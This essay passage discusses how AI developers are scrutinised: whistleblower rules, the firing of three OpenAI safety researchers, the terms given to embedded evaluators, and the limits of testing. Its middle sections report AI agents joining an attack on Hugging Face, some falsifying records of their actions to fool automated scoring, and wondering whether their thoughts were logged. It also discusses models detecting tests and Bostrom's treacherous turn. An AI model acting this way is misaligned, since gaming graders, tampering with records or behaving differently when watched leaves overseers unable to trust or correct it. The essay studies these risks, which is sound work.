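Insiders' testimony and papers eventually exposed the cigarette companies, and AI companies' employees could do the same much sooner. In 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not to retaliate against people who go public when that fails, according to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. That July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, according to Zonebourse's *Les dénonciateurs d'OpenAI demandent à la SEC d'enquêter*. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*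 reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had already removed the clauses that bound staff to silence and let it take back their stock options.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain managers. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, which became the subject of a dispute a year later.

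In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI replied that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, which gives no details of what the three had done.

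Outsiders cannot tell from the public statements whether OpenAI retaliated, since it would probably have denied doing so either way. But the firings could discourage other employees even if they were not retaliation. Employees who do not know which conversation with an evaluator got a colleague fired will find it safest to say very little to evaluators.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can examine a company's records without anyone having to leak them, but until recently they depended heavily on the company's goodwill. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

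The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave outsiders more freedom. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe its terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its model. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, including one OpenAI had requested, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR had recommended investigating the last of these after any such incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root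 cause investigations*.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for the general terms of the investigation. To show readers whether this mattered, the investigators stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they noted in the text. METR had included the same kind of statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies. This safeguard is simple and useful because readers can treat a report without such a statement as a warning.

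In September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Yet as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

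Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Six METR employees therefore get office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. However, they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can insist on narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs permission to publish.

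OpenAI's terms, announced on 16 November, are tighter. OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows the company to redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence even if it supports Apollo's conclusions, but may not remove it merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the missing evidence affects its report. It can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the assessments, but points out that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety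 commitments.

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that OpenAI decides in advance which employees they may freely talk to. OpenAI answers that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements (both in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). METR's first assessment will cover a single large training run, and a good result would be little evidence about the others. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed (quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026; the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI).

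Redactions will be hard to interpret under either company's terms. A company's training methods are trade secrets but can also be evidence of how dangerous its model is, so companies would redact some of the same passages whether or not they were hiding danger. Evaluators can reduce this problem by stating which conclusions a redaction weakens, and both companies now seem to allow this in their fullest agreements. Apollo's and METR's reports will show how well this works.

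### Bostrom's argument about a patient system

Even an evaluator with complete access could misjudge a system that was hiding something. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers a system that understands its own situation and has aims its makers would not want. While it is weak, people can correct it or switch it off if it reveals those aims, so it does better by cooperating. A cleverer system would foresee this more reliably, so its behaviour might improve as it became more capable. Once it was too strong to stop, it would have no further reason to cooperate. Bostrom calls this change the *treacherous turn*. If he is right, a long record of good behaviour in the laboratory does not show that such a system is safe to release.

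The argument applies only to some systems. A system whose only goal is to finish its present task gains nothing by waiting for years. A system might also start forming harmful plans before it could hide them well, in which case its developers would catch some clumsy early attempts.

Around 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues examined some 1,300 records of what agents had done and found that at least 20% of the agents had clearly shown interest in tampering with those records. About 7% of the records contained false entries. The entries they found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

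In every case they saw, the agents wrote that their purpose was to fool the automated program that would score their test, and did not write about fooling people. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and were looking for a way to pass anyway. These cases show that a system can set out to falsify evidence for an ordinary reason, without any hostility to people, though this is not the long-term plan that Bostrom describes. A person who later relied on the same records would be misled just as much.

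One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is possible if later systems hide things better, but it is a guess about systems nobody has examined.

### Whether written reasoning will stay useful

The investigators learned much about the agents' purposes because the agents wrote them down. Many AI models reason in writing before they act, and the agents in July did little to disguise this reasoning even when they tried to disguise their actions.

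Later agents may be more careful. Wijk and colleagues quote one that wondered whether anyone was logging its thoughts. An agent that knew people would read its thoughts might write something else.

Korbak wrote that he had spent months warning that developers are losing the ability to monitor what agents think, and that he believed OpenAI fired him because of these warnings. OpenAI denies that this was the reason, but it does not dispute that the problem is important. In the statement that Financial Express reproduces, it agreed with the three researchers that keeping advanced models open to monitoring requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. Such a commitment would matter most if models with less readable reasoning turned out to be cheaper or more capable, because a company that kept its models readable would then fall behind.

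### What good behaviour in a test is worth

Models increasingly detect when people are testing them. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers that it thought this was a test and would prefer them to be honest about it. It showed such awareness in about 13% of one set of automated tests, and Anthropic took this as an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic, according to G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”*, a Romanian account of a report in *The Guardian*.

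The likelihood ratio shows how much this matters. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has bad aims, and the model then passes a test. A model with good aims passes 95% of the time, since it may still make mistakes. The other figures are also invented, but they show the pattern:

| How often the model can tell it is a test | Chance that a model with bad aims passes | Likelihood ratio | Belief in bad aims after a pass |
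|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 0.32 | 7% |
| Often | 75% | 0.79 | 16% |
| Always | 95% | 1 | 20% |

A pass is quite reassuring if the model cannot recognise the test. If it always can, even repeated passes are worthless. Five independent passes would bring the evaluator's estimate of the risk below 0.1% if the model never recognised a test, but would leave it at 20% if it always did.

Good behaviour is still never proof of bad aims. In the most suspicious case, a model with bad aims would pass every test, while a well-meaning one would fail 5% of them. A pass would then raise the estimated chance of bad aims from 20% to just under 21%. Someone who takes a model's good behaviour as a sign that it is biding its time repeats Earl Warren's mistake about the absence of sabotage.

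Evaluators rarely know which row of the table applies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 at least said it suspected it was being tested. According to G4Media, Anthropic, which had run the tests with Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute, said this raised the question of whether earlier models had recognised that tests were fictional and played along. If they had, their good results were less reliable than they seemed at the time.

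Counting only the runs in which a model did not mention a test would help somewhat, but a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

Even a test that no model could recognise would cover only the situations its designers thought of. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research warns in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers may not learn much about other settings from test results. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, adds that results vary for many more reasons when several agents work together. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the investigators thought the agents had achieved things together that none of them would probably have managed alone, so tests of one agent at a time could easily have missed the danger.

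### Whether AI systems spread disbelief in the danger

An AI system that tried to convince people that AI is harmless would be the closest real equivalent to the devil in the saying. Nobody appears to have published evidence that any system has done this. A chatbot that tells a user not to worry about AI may only be repeating what it learned in training, so a reassuring answer is not evidence of such an attempt.

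The closest case on record to such concealment is a bias in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The records were so long that the three investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of them, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and they feared that its summaries made the agents' deceptions look more innocent than they were. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. A model that had played no part in the attack might have been safer, though it could easily have had the same bias.
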